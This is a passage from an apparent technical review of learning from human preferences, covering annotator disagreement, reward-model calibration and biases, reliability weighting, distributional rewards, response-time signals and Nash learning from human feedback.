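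People's suggestions rarely overlap, and 88% of the titles were named by only one person. A list that matches four people's suggestions can therefore score zero if the method happens to score it against the fifth person's. Li and colleagues found that the choice of person explained 85% of the variance in the training signal for films, 66% for books and 79% for music. In 55% of the comparisons for films, all eight lists received the same score, so the model learned nothing from those comparisons.

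ReMaRk gives credit for a title if anyone who replied had named it. The share of film comparisons with no signal fell to 12%, and the model needed 25–53% as many training steps to match the score that the old method reached in 2,000. Once neither method was still improving, their final results were often close. This fits the theory, since averaging over people reduces random variation in each update without changing its average direction, if the scale of the updates stays fixed.

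An ordinary reward model combines its annotators' judgements before reinforcement learning begins, so chatbots trained that way avoid this source of noise. Combining judgements is also easier for film recommendations, because a list can include everyone's suggestions. But ReMaRk discards some information about people's preferences, because it counts a title that one person named as much as one that everyone named.

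## How can the gap be detected?

A developer can look for the gap by checking each stage from the raw labels to the trained policy. Testing only the finished policy may show that people dislike it, but not whether the labels, the reward model, an added signal or the optimisation is responsible.

### Keep every individual label

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was, so Zhang and colleagues needed each annotator's answer to study disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

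Each record should include a code for the annotator, both responses, the models that wrote them, their order on the screen and any tie. The developer can use the codes to report results by group and to check whether annotators repeat their own answers. If several people have judged every pair among three responses, the developer can calculate the cycle sum.

Careful records don't help if too few people judged each pair. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained LLM judges to estimate how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Most existing datasets have too few raters per item for reliable estimates, so the paper used about 110,000 labels from Gemini-2.5-Flash instead. A judge trained this way learns how often Gemini's answers vary, which may differ from how often people disagree.

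### Compare margins with vote shares

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the matching reward margin is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A reward model that predicts 80% has a margin of 1.39. Both margins rank A first, so they score the same on an ordinary accuracy test, but they can lead to very different policies. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and λ is 0.1, the optimal policy writes A about 58 times as often as B with the smaller margin and about a million times as often with the larger one.

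The comparison is simple to calculate but needs a lot of labels. When n people judge a pair, the standard error of the vote share v is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}} \approx \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for a fairly even split. A 60–40 split is 10 points from even, so telling them apart at two standard errors requires a standard error of 5 points, or about 100 labels on that one pair. Even the 25 labels per pair in *Artificial Hivemind* leave a standard error of 10 points.

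Developers therefore need to pool similar pairs. They can take all the unseen pairs for which the model predicts a preference of 75% to 85%, then calculate the share of labels that favour the response it scored higher. With 500 such pairs and four labels on each, the standard error is at most about 2 points, so a share of 60% would clearly show that the model is overconfident.

Grouping pairs by the model's prediction is safer than grouping them by the vote. Four annotators will split 2–2 about 26% of the time on a pair that divides the public 70–30. Pairs with 2–2 votes will therefore include many with a real majority, and a reward model that correctly predicts 70% for them will look overconfident. Zhang and colleagues sorted pairs by the votes, so their finding that reward models were about as confident on divided pairs as on agreed ones calls for some caution.

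The comparison also needs a stated rule for counting ties. Zhang and colleagues also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a larger public reward model. On average it gave its favoured response an 84% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most of them called the pair a tie. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so whether 76% is too high depends on how we count them. If six in ten annotators call a tie and the other four prefer A, A's vote share is 100% if we drop the ties and 70% if we count each as half a vote.

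A pool's average prediction can also be right when the individual predictions are wrong. If the model predicts 70% for every pair, but half of the pairs split 90–10 and the rest split evenly, the average is correct and every prediction is off by 20 points. Repeating the comparison by topic, length and annotator group can expose some of these errors. Overconfidence matters less when it is uniform than when it is uneven, because a single scaling factor can correct it. Doubling every margin, for example, has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving λ.

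Correlations between rewards and human ratings are harder to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* found that the scores of six leading reward models correlated less with people's average ratings when responses were similar in quality or annotators disagreed. Some of that drop would occur even with a good reward model, because the average ratings of similar responses vary less, and more of that variation is sampling error.

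The developer should then repeat the comparison with the complete reward, including any safety, length or rubric terms. If the preference score ranks a pair as people did but the complete reward reverses the order, the added terms caused the reversal.

### Look for patterns in the contradictions

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project before and after it learned from Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended targets, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive tone. The researchers then calculated three measures:

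- Feature imprint is the number of reward points associated with a feature when the prompt and other features stay the same. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81.
- Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the response that the annotator rejected above the one they chose. It fell from 43% to 26%.
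- Alignment robustness measures whether the reward still agrees with the annotator after a language model rewrites the responses in a different style. In a 1% sample of the data, agreement fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new contradiction rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

The reward model contradicted a quarter of these labels, even though it was trained on them. The last column of the table below covers only pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo rated one response as more helpful or harmless than the other.

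| Reward model's agreement with the annotator | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Began to agree | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed before and after training | 18% | 34% |
| Stopped agreeing | 8% | 47% |

Contradictions were more common when the rejected response was eloquent or harmless, or when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo also rated 73% of pairs as no different in helpfulness or harmlessness. Revel and colleagues conclude that ambiguous comparisons explain part of the resistance. That is plausible, but the two models could also apply the same standard of harmlessness, one the annotators didn't use.

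As with InstructGPT's reward models, errors on individual labels don't show how often the reward contradicts a group's preference, since even a reward that always matched the majority would contradict every dissenting label. But the method does produce a list of suspicious pairs to show to more people. If eight out of ten new annotators make the same choice as the original one, the reward is probably wrong. If they split evenly, the original label was weak evidence of what the group prefers.

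### Change one thing at a time

A reward model can do well on ordinary test pairs even if its scores depend little on the question. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with pairs of similar prompts that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. They checked whether a reward model scores the right answer to a prompt above the answer to the other prompt, and whether it scores an answer higher with its own prompt than with the other one.

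| | Right answer to a given prompt | Right prompt for a given answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward models built on LLaMA-7B | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

The same kind of reward model scored 75.6% on ordinary test pairs. Those pairs usually contain two responses to the same question, so the model can do well by recognising good writing without learning to check whether an answer fits the question.

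The result in the last column is less worrying than it looks, because a reward model could fail this half of the test and still correctly rank the responses to each prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss only compares responses to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common zero point.

Shen and colleagues also trained two policies to answer Stack Exchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with a version trained further on contrasting prompts. On 500 unseen questions, people preferred the second policy's answer 42.2% of the time, preferred the first policy's answer 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Average usefulness rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but factual accuracy rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%. The reward model's better performance on the contrast test carried over to the policy for only some qualities.

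The reward models in that study are now old. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran controlled tests on five others, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, they compared how the models scored a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a longer version of that correct answer. An older model favoured the longer version. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they more often preferred the wrong answer to the long correct one.

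They also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it, and hedging correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Removing one direction from a reward model's internal representation reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and position. Sycophancy and sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models were harder to remove.

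Edited pairs are good evidence of what changes a reward, but annotators never judged them. People may penalize hedging as much as the reward model does. To find out whether the bias came from the annotators, a developer has to show them the same edited pairs and compare the change in their votes with the change in the reward.

### Choose what people should review

Nobody can check every response, so the developer needs some way to choose. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for responses that the reward model scores highly but the base model, the policy before reward training, is unlikely to write, or the reverse. They generate several responses to each prompt and calculate

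$$\text{conflict}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{s_r}-\frac{\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{s_\pi}\right|$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation over the responses to that prompt. A response whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 1 below has a conflict score of 2.5.

They also compare the two models' rankings. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and if the models order 10 pairs the same way and 18 differently, their agreement is (10 − 18)/28, or −0.29. They send a prompt to reviewers if this agreement is low and the average conflict is high. They then use the reviewers' answers to correct the reward model, and use the corrected model to train the policy.

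The strictest thresholds for average conflict were 1.6 in the safety experiment and 1.5 in the helpfulness one. These are demanding, since two unrelated sets of roughly bell-shaped scores would average about 1.1 and two exactly opposite sets about 1.6. With those thresholds, the trained policies scored as follows:

| How the researchers corrected the reward | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
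|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Reviews of randomly chosen responses | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| The same number of high-conflict responses | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Stronger reward models, rather than people, did these reviews. They seem to have supplied the final scores as well, which would favour a method that learned from them. Using GPT-4o as the reviewer gave similar gains (−3.53 against −1.46 for random selection on safety, and 3.31 against 1.06 on helpfulness), so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

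Liu and colleagues also point out that stricter thresholds produced better policies from fewer reviews. But random selection's safety score also improved, from 2.27 to −0.64, as the number of reviews fell, so something other than better targeting must have contributed. Comparing methods at the same threshold is more reliable.

This kind of search misses errors that the base model and the reward model share. If both favour a flattering answer, they don't conflict, so nobody reviews the answer. Liu and colleagues treat agreement as low-risk because they assume a strong base model, but a strong model can still have learned common misconceptions. The measure can also wrongly flag long answers, because the log-probability of a whole response falls with every word.

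A simple precaution is to choose some of the responses for review at random. If a shared error affects 2% of responses, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of containing at least one example, although the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### Describe the preferences in words

The checks above work best when the developer already suspects a specific problem, such as a length bias. Other methods search the data for patterns and describe them in ordinary language.

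In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) have a language model read each comparison and suggest principles that could explain the choice. They group similar principles, keep one from each group, and then select those that best predict people's choices. A language model then tries to reproduce the original choices using only this short list.

Language models already agree with many human preferences, so they may predict them well even without the list of principles. To test whether the list helped, the researchers reversed every label in AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons. GPT-4o matched 61% of the reversed labels with the list and 34% without it. The list clearly contained information about the data, but it left out a good deal.

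Using this method, Findeis and colleagues found that the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted about 57% of choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM. A principle favouring neutrality over information predicted 58% of the PRISM choices it applied to, but only 41% in Chatbot Arena. The researchers warn that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them.

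In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtract one list from the other and train a small network to describe the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature. The researchers can then separate the ways the responses differ, which determine what preferences the dataset can measure, from what annotators actually preferred.

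These features captured about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. They also matched 60% of the explanations annotators wrote, while randomly chosen inactive features matched 33%. The table lists some of the preferences found across datasets, after adjusting for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, points |
|---|---|---:|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
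| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversy | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The last row shows why someone should read the examples behind a feature. In these examples, the responses brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation for the preference, because three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could wrongly learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

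The refusals that LMArena voters rejected were often correct responses to harmful requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these comparisons and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no clear loss on other tests. Reversing the labels may well be the right decision, but it deliberately departs from what the voters said to make the reward safer, so the developer should record it as a policy choice.

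Both methods describe a dataset, but detecting the gap also requires a description of the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) provides one. From 50 pairs scored by one public model, it identified six possible biases, including higher scores for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A developer could describe people's choices and the reward model's predictions on the same pairs, then look for features that have a larger effect on one than on the other.

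That comparison should use the model's predicted probabilities, not just which response it scores higher. Suppose responses with headings get 60% of the votes in every pair. A reward model with the correct margin of 0.41 will score the response with headings higher every time, so counting only which response scores higher would suggest a large bias that doesn't exist.

### Test the trained policy on new people

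Training pushes the policy towards responses that may not appear in any earlier dataset, so people also need to judge the trained policy's responses. The evaluators should include people who supplied no training labels, and the prompts should be new to both the policy and the reward model. Each evaluator compares responses from the trained policy and the reference policy, shown in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which.

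An average can hide a group that is worse off. If nine-tenths of evaluators prefer the new policy 58% of the time and the rest prefer it only 40% of the time, the overall win rate is 56%. In a test of 1,000 comparisons, the smaller group supplies about 100, which is barely enough to distinguish 40% from an even split. Developers may need to recruit extra people from small groups and then weight the overall result to correct for the extra recruits. Having each person judge many prompts would also help find people who are regularly worse off under the new policy but share no demographic trait.

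An LLM judge is a poor substitute at this stage. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and that they penalise models for refusing unsafe requests or asking what an unclear prompt means. Human evaluators' preferences also affect the result. When Movva and colleagues applied their safety relabelling to the LMArena leaderboard, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points.

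A bad result is easier to diagnose if some of the original annotators also evaluate the new policy. If they like it and the new evaluators don't, the training labels probably came from too narrow a group or were made under different instructions. If both groups dislike it although its reward rose, the fault is more likely to lie in the reward or the optimisation. Testing versions saved earlier in training can help distinguish these two causes, because people should prefer some of the earlier versions if over-optimisation is the cause.

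## When should disagreement be removed from the data, and when kept?

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer response A to response B. A developer could train on the majority's answer, train on the 60–40 split, or leave the pair out. The right choice depends on what the annotators are there to do.

In Coyne's terms, annotators may extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. If they extend the designers' judgement, a 60–40 split means many of them misread what the designers wanted. The designers can then settle the case themselves, even against the majority. When the designers have no time to check, the majority's answer is a reasonable substitute.

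If annotators provide evidence about a fact, the majority is probably right, but 60% is not the probability that it is right. Suppose ten people judge which of two responses gives the correct dose of a medicine. Each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and neither response was more likely to be correct beforehand. If six choose A and four choose B, the odds that A is correct are

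$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{6-4} \approx 5.4$$

which is a probability of 84%. With 60 votes to 40, the odds exceed 20 million to one. Real annotators share misconceptions, so their votes are weaker evidence than this, but a vote share of 0.6 will often understate how likely A is to be correct.

Annotators' answers can also be evidence of what the public thinks. A 60–40 split is then the finding itself, and replacing it with the majority label would make a divided public look unanimous.

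If annotators have authority, the developer needs a fair way to settle their disagreements. Coyne doesn't choose a rule, but notes that people often have reason to accept majority rule even when they lose, particularly if they have a chance to win other votes. People who lose every time have less reason to accept it.

The role also determines whom to recruit and whether agreement is a sign of good work. The last column gives Coyne's own examples.

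| Annotators' role | Whom to recruit | Is agreement a useful check? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Whether the model should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Yes | Whether a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | No | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is offensive |
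| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | Whether the model should take a side in a political controversy |

Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. InstructGPT's contractors had to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but this instruction didn't specify whose standard to apply. He suspects that such vagueness partly explains why annotators often disagree. Even with separate labels, someone still has to decide how much each quality counts.

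Röttger and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2022 between two kinds of annotation guidelines. Under prescriptive guidelines, all annotators apply one standard, so disagreement points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, so disagreement is part of the result. A developer has to choose between the two before collecting labels, because prescriptive labels don't record the opinions annotators set aside to apply the standard.

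### Removing or correcting labels

A developer can most easily justify removing a label when the annotator misread an instruction or made a mistake they would admit. Many filters remove more than these errors. For example, NVIDIA's team excluded the samples on which annotators disagreed most from HelpSteer2.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, removed the MultiPref comparisons in which annotators were least confident, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rest with DPO. They also tested their own method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), which infers a new label for each pair and gives some pairs more weight than others.

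The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model, according to an LLM judge. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length.

| Training on MultiPref | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| DPO, unweighted vote | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO, least confident comparisons removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| DPO, RGPO's pair weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
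| DPO, RGPO's new labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| DPO, full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The confidence filter improved both measures slightly, but the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell by 0.8 points. These benchmarks also can't measure how much a filter harms people with minority tastes. When Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge pairs from MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). A policy that favored the majority's preferences more strongly could therefore score better while serving everyone else worse.

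A reward model trained without the divided pairs still has to score similar responses later. If the more detailed response won most of the remaining pairs, the model may score detailed responses much higher even where readers are split.

### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

RGPO builds on a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that every pair has a true answer (A, B or a tie), which nobody observes, and estimates the answers and the annotators' reliability together:

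1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator, calculate how often they say A, B or "tie" when the current guess is A, and likewise when it is B or a tie.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each true answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In the third step, the probability that the true answer to pair i is t is

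$$\gamma_{it} \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

Here π_t is how common answer t is overall, and C is the rate at which annotator j gives the answer y_ij when the truth is t. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. Leaving ties aside, the odds for A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so A is more likely to be correct even though most of the annotators chose B.

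An annotator's reliability score is their rate of correct answers, averaged over the three possible truths. RGPO drops every pair whose most probable answer is a tie. It then calculates each remaining pair's weight from the entropy H of the reliability-weighted vote, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split:

$$\text{weight} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(1-H)+1\big)$$

A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators gets 0.51. The lower weight makes the split pair count for less in training, but it doesn't set a smaller target margin. The loss on that pair alone still keeps falling as the margin grows.

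Huang and colleagues trained two base models on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On the two measures in the table above, adding RGPO to DPO changed win rates by between −1.1 and +3.0 points, and seven of the eight changes were gains. Some gains were much larger with SimPO, another way of training directly on comparisons, but SimPO had sometimes failed badly without RGPO. On HelpSteer2, for example, adding RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 6.1% to 26.1%, still below the 36.9% it had before any preference training.

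These gains probably did not come from identifying reliable people. HelpSteer2 does not record which annotator gave each label, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as one annotator, which reduced a pool of roughly 1,000 people to six "annotators". RGPO still helped, and it classified many more pairs as ties than the unweighted vote did (29% against 12% in MultiPref, and 32% against 12% in HelpSteer2). Dropping ambiguous pairs may therefore account for much of the improvement. A useful control would drop the same number of pairs using only the raw votes.

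RGPO's calculation also can't reliably distinguish a careless annotator from someone with a consistent minority view. Suppose ten people judge many pairs that differ only in length, with no ties. Six always choose the shorter response and four always choose the longer one. Starting from the majority vote, the calculation ends up treating the shorter response as correct in every pair. It then gives the four a reliability of 0, lower than the 0.5 it would give someone who chose by tossing a coin.

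Because the four who vote for the longer response are always "wrong", the calculation counts their votes as further evidence for the shorter one. Their scores of 0 also remove them from the weighted vote, so a 6–4 split looks unanimous and gets the maximum weight.

Most minorities agree with everyone else on many questions, but a reliability score still can't distinguish their consistent disagreement from guessing. An annotator who consistently opposes the majority on 30% of pairs has a reliability of 0.7, and so does one who answers correctly on 40% of pairs and guesses on the other 60%. Asking the same questions again would separate them, since the first would repeat every answer and the second only about 70%. Huang and colleagues did not test how RGPO treats stable minorities. They report that the lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs.

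Reliability weighting is therefore reasonable when annotators stand in for the designers or report on a fact. But when annotators represent the public, it can remove the views of the people the developer recruited them to represent.

### Training on vote shares

A developer can keep the dissenting votes by training on the vote share instead of the majority label. For a 60–40 pair, the loss is then smallest at a margin of 0.41. Using every annotator's label as a separate training example has the same effect. The developer doesn't need an accurate vote share for each pair, because errors in individual shares tend to cancel out across similar pairs.

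Zhang and colleagues' results show that training on all annotators' labels, instead of only the majority label, corrects a reward model's overconfidence on average. Trained on MultiPref's majority labels, their model gave its preferred response an average 76% chance of winning, but it matched only 66% of individual annotators' choices. Trained on all the labels, it gave an average chance of 65% and matched 65% of choices. On HelpSteer2, it predicted 73% and matched 68% with majority labels, and predicted 69% and matched 68% with all labels. Using all the labels lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

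The reward model trained on all of MultiPref's labels still failed to distinguish pairs that divide people from pairs that don't. Even a reward margin that accurately reflects how people split doesn't preserve that split in the final policy if the KL penalty is weak. Switching from majority labels to vote shares also changes the voting rule from Copeland's to Borda's.

### Predicting a range of scores

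Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method predicts how much people's valuations of a response vary, as well as their average. In one version, the model gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a random annotator prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response with a large s wins closer to half its comparisons against any opponent, and this pattern lets the model estimate s from single votes.

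The researchers applied the method to the jailbreak experiment, in which an ordinary reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. They reduced such errors by ranking responses by the low end of their predicted score range. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean score of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 2, because some annotators judged its usefulness and others its danger, while a refusal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks higher when each is scored one standard deviation below its mean, at −0.5 compared with −1.8.

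The same caution can hurt a minority. If telling students about the Pell Grant has a value of 4 for a fifth of them and −0.5 for the rest, its average value is 0.4. A ranking based on the low end of those values would still favor leaving the information out, because most students are slightly worse off with it. Cautious ranking is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for ordinary disagreements about what is useful.

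Zhang and colleagues' version also uses ties and strength of preference. It treats a difference in value of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to predict how annotators' answers divide among these categories. It also accounts for the likelihood that someone who likes one of two similar responses will like the other.

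The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each model recognised divided pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref choices matched | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 choices matched | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One score, majority labels | 66% | 0.46 | 68% | 0.48 |
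| One score, all labels | 65% | 0.44 | 68% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53% | 0.55 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66% | 0.62 | 68% | 0.58 |
| Predicted split of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 66% | 0.65 |

The best model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over ordinary reward models, which had done slightly worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.62 is still weak. If the scores for divided and agreed pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged a third of the divided pairs would also flag a fifth of the agreed ones.

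Such a model is more useful for choosing what people should review. Zhang and colleagues used the ratings model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an LLM judge. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. In six ambiguous cases, a model asked the user to clarify, and that response lost in five. A developer can exclude these prompts from a general test of ability and still use them to examine how a model handles disagreement.

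### Asking annotators for more

Better modelling can't recover information that people's answers don't contain. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness might prefer the first. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish the two responses.

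Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per person can. They assume that a response's value to someone is a weighted sum of its features, with each person having their own weights. They also scale everyone's weights to the same overall size, and assume that the developer can produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features.

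Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average value. This is consistent with the minimum loss that Gölz and colleagues proved, because they allowed some people to care more than others overall. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone cares the same amount overall, so someone who cares little about one feature must care more about another.

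One comparison per person still can't measure how far people differ. If half of them want formal answers and the other half want the opposite just as strongly, they will split evenly on every question. They would also split evenly if they disagreed about length instead. With two questions each, people who choose the formal answer once will tend to choose it again, so their answers show what they disagree about. Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per person are enough to identify the full distribution of weights.

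The number of people needed grows with the number of features. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues lists 4,096 features for the internal representation of LLaMA 7B. With that many, the simplest estimate of the average person's weights would need about 640,000 people to keep the typical error to 0.1, where each person's weights form a vector of length 1. Estimating how people differ would take even more people. A developer would need a much shorter list of features, which might not capture people's real preferences.

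One answer per person is enough if it also records whether the preference is strong or weak. The proof assumes that "strong" means the same size of difference for everyone. But annotators use rating scales very differently, so some would appear to care more only because they choose extreme answers.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses also provides information that pairwise choices lack. Suppose people compare a formal, a neutral and a casual answer. In one population, half the people rank them in that order and the other half in reverse. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Each pair of answers ties in both populations, but nobody in the first would pick the neutral answer as best, while a third of the second would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions about how people value responses, best-of-three choices identify the distribution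 of preferences almost completely. Developers who collect full rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, may already have this information if they keep the rankings whole.

Response time could reveal strength of preference without an extra question. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person's leaning drifts randomly towards one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, b, and then they choose. If one option is worth v more to them, they choose it with probability σ(2bv), as in the Bradley–Terry model, and take on average

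$$\frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

units of time. Consider again the even vote in which about a third of people gained 4 from response A and the rest lost 1. Those figures are log-odds, which here equal 2bv, so with b at 1 they correspond to differences in value of 2 and 0.5. The first group would take about 0.48 units on average and the second about 0.92. The method gives fast choices more weight, and the weighted average converges on the average difference in value. Under its assumptions, one timed choice from each anonymous person is enough to avoid the minimum loss that comparisons alone impose.

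The main assumption is that everyone has the same threshold, which the method estimates from the response times. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulations and on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated importance of money and delay with the average of estimates made for each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity to that average was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without them, so both estimates were close, though the problem had only two features.

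Decision times are much harder to interpret when people compare chatbot responses, because they spend most of the time reading. A slow reader could appear indifferent, and a careless annotator who clicks at once could appear to have a strong preference. The researchers discuss adjusting for reading time and differences in caution, but haven't tested the method on such comparisons. Developers could start recording decision times now and check them against how strongly annotators say they prefer a response before using them in a reward.

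## Can a model be trained without a single shared reward?

Methods that use richer questions or better noise models still usually give each response a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses together and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent a Condorcet cycle, which no set of scores can do. In the ideal case, its estimate for one pair also doesn't depend on which other responses are in the data, whereas a reward model's scores do.

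The preference model then supplies the payoff in a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt, and a policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its response. Training looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

which is the policy that does best against its most dangerous opponent. Both players have the same options, so this policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. It is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing policy alone.

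### What the equilibrium policy answers

Take the cycle formed by three equal groups, in which each majority is two thirds. A policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C. A policy that gives each response a third of the time has no such weakness. If its opponent always answers A, it wins with probability

$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12$$

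counting identical responses as half a win, and the sum is the same if the opponent always answers B or C.

The shares are less intuitive when the groups differ in size. In Mishra's example, the equilibrium policy answers A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, even though the Bradley–Terry fit gave A the lowest score. Only C beats A, and C is a risky answer because it loses to B by 75% to 25%.

When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the colour survey, it always answers blue, because a policy that sometimes answers red or green loses on average to one that only answers blue.

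Voting theorists described this solution, called a maximal lottery, decades earlier. It is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options such that no other set beats it by expected majority margin. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning's target is the maximal lottery, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. Halpern and colleagues state the equivalence more narrowly, for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no KL penalty. Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's contradiction by returning probabilities instead of a ranking, and they satisfy versions of his conditions adapted to lotteries. Adding near-duplicates of a response can change the lottery, although adding exact duplicates doesn't.

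Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated choices between colours. Their self-play policy answered blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option. When the preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF policy switched from blue to red when green was added as an option, and it arbitrarily settled on green when the preferences formed a cycle. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but it used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it doesn't show how the method performs in open conversation.

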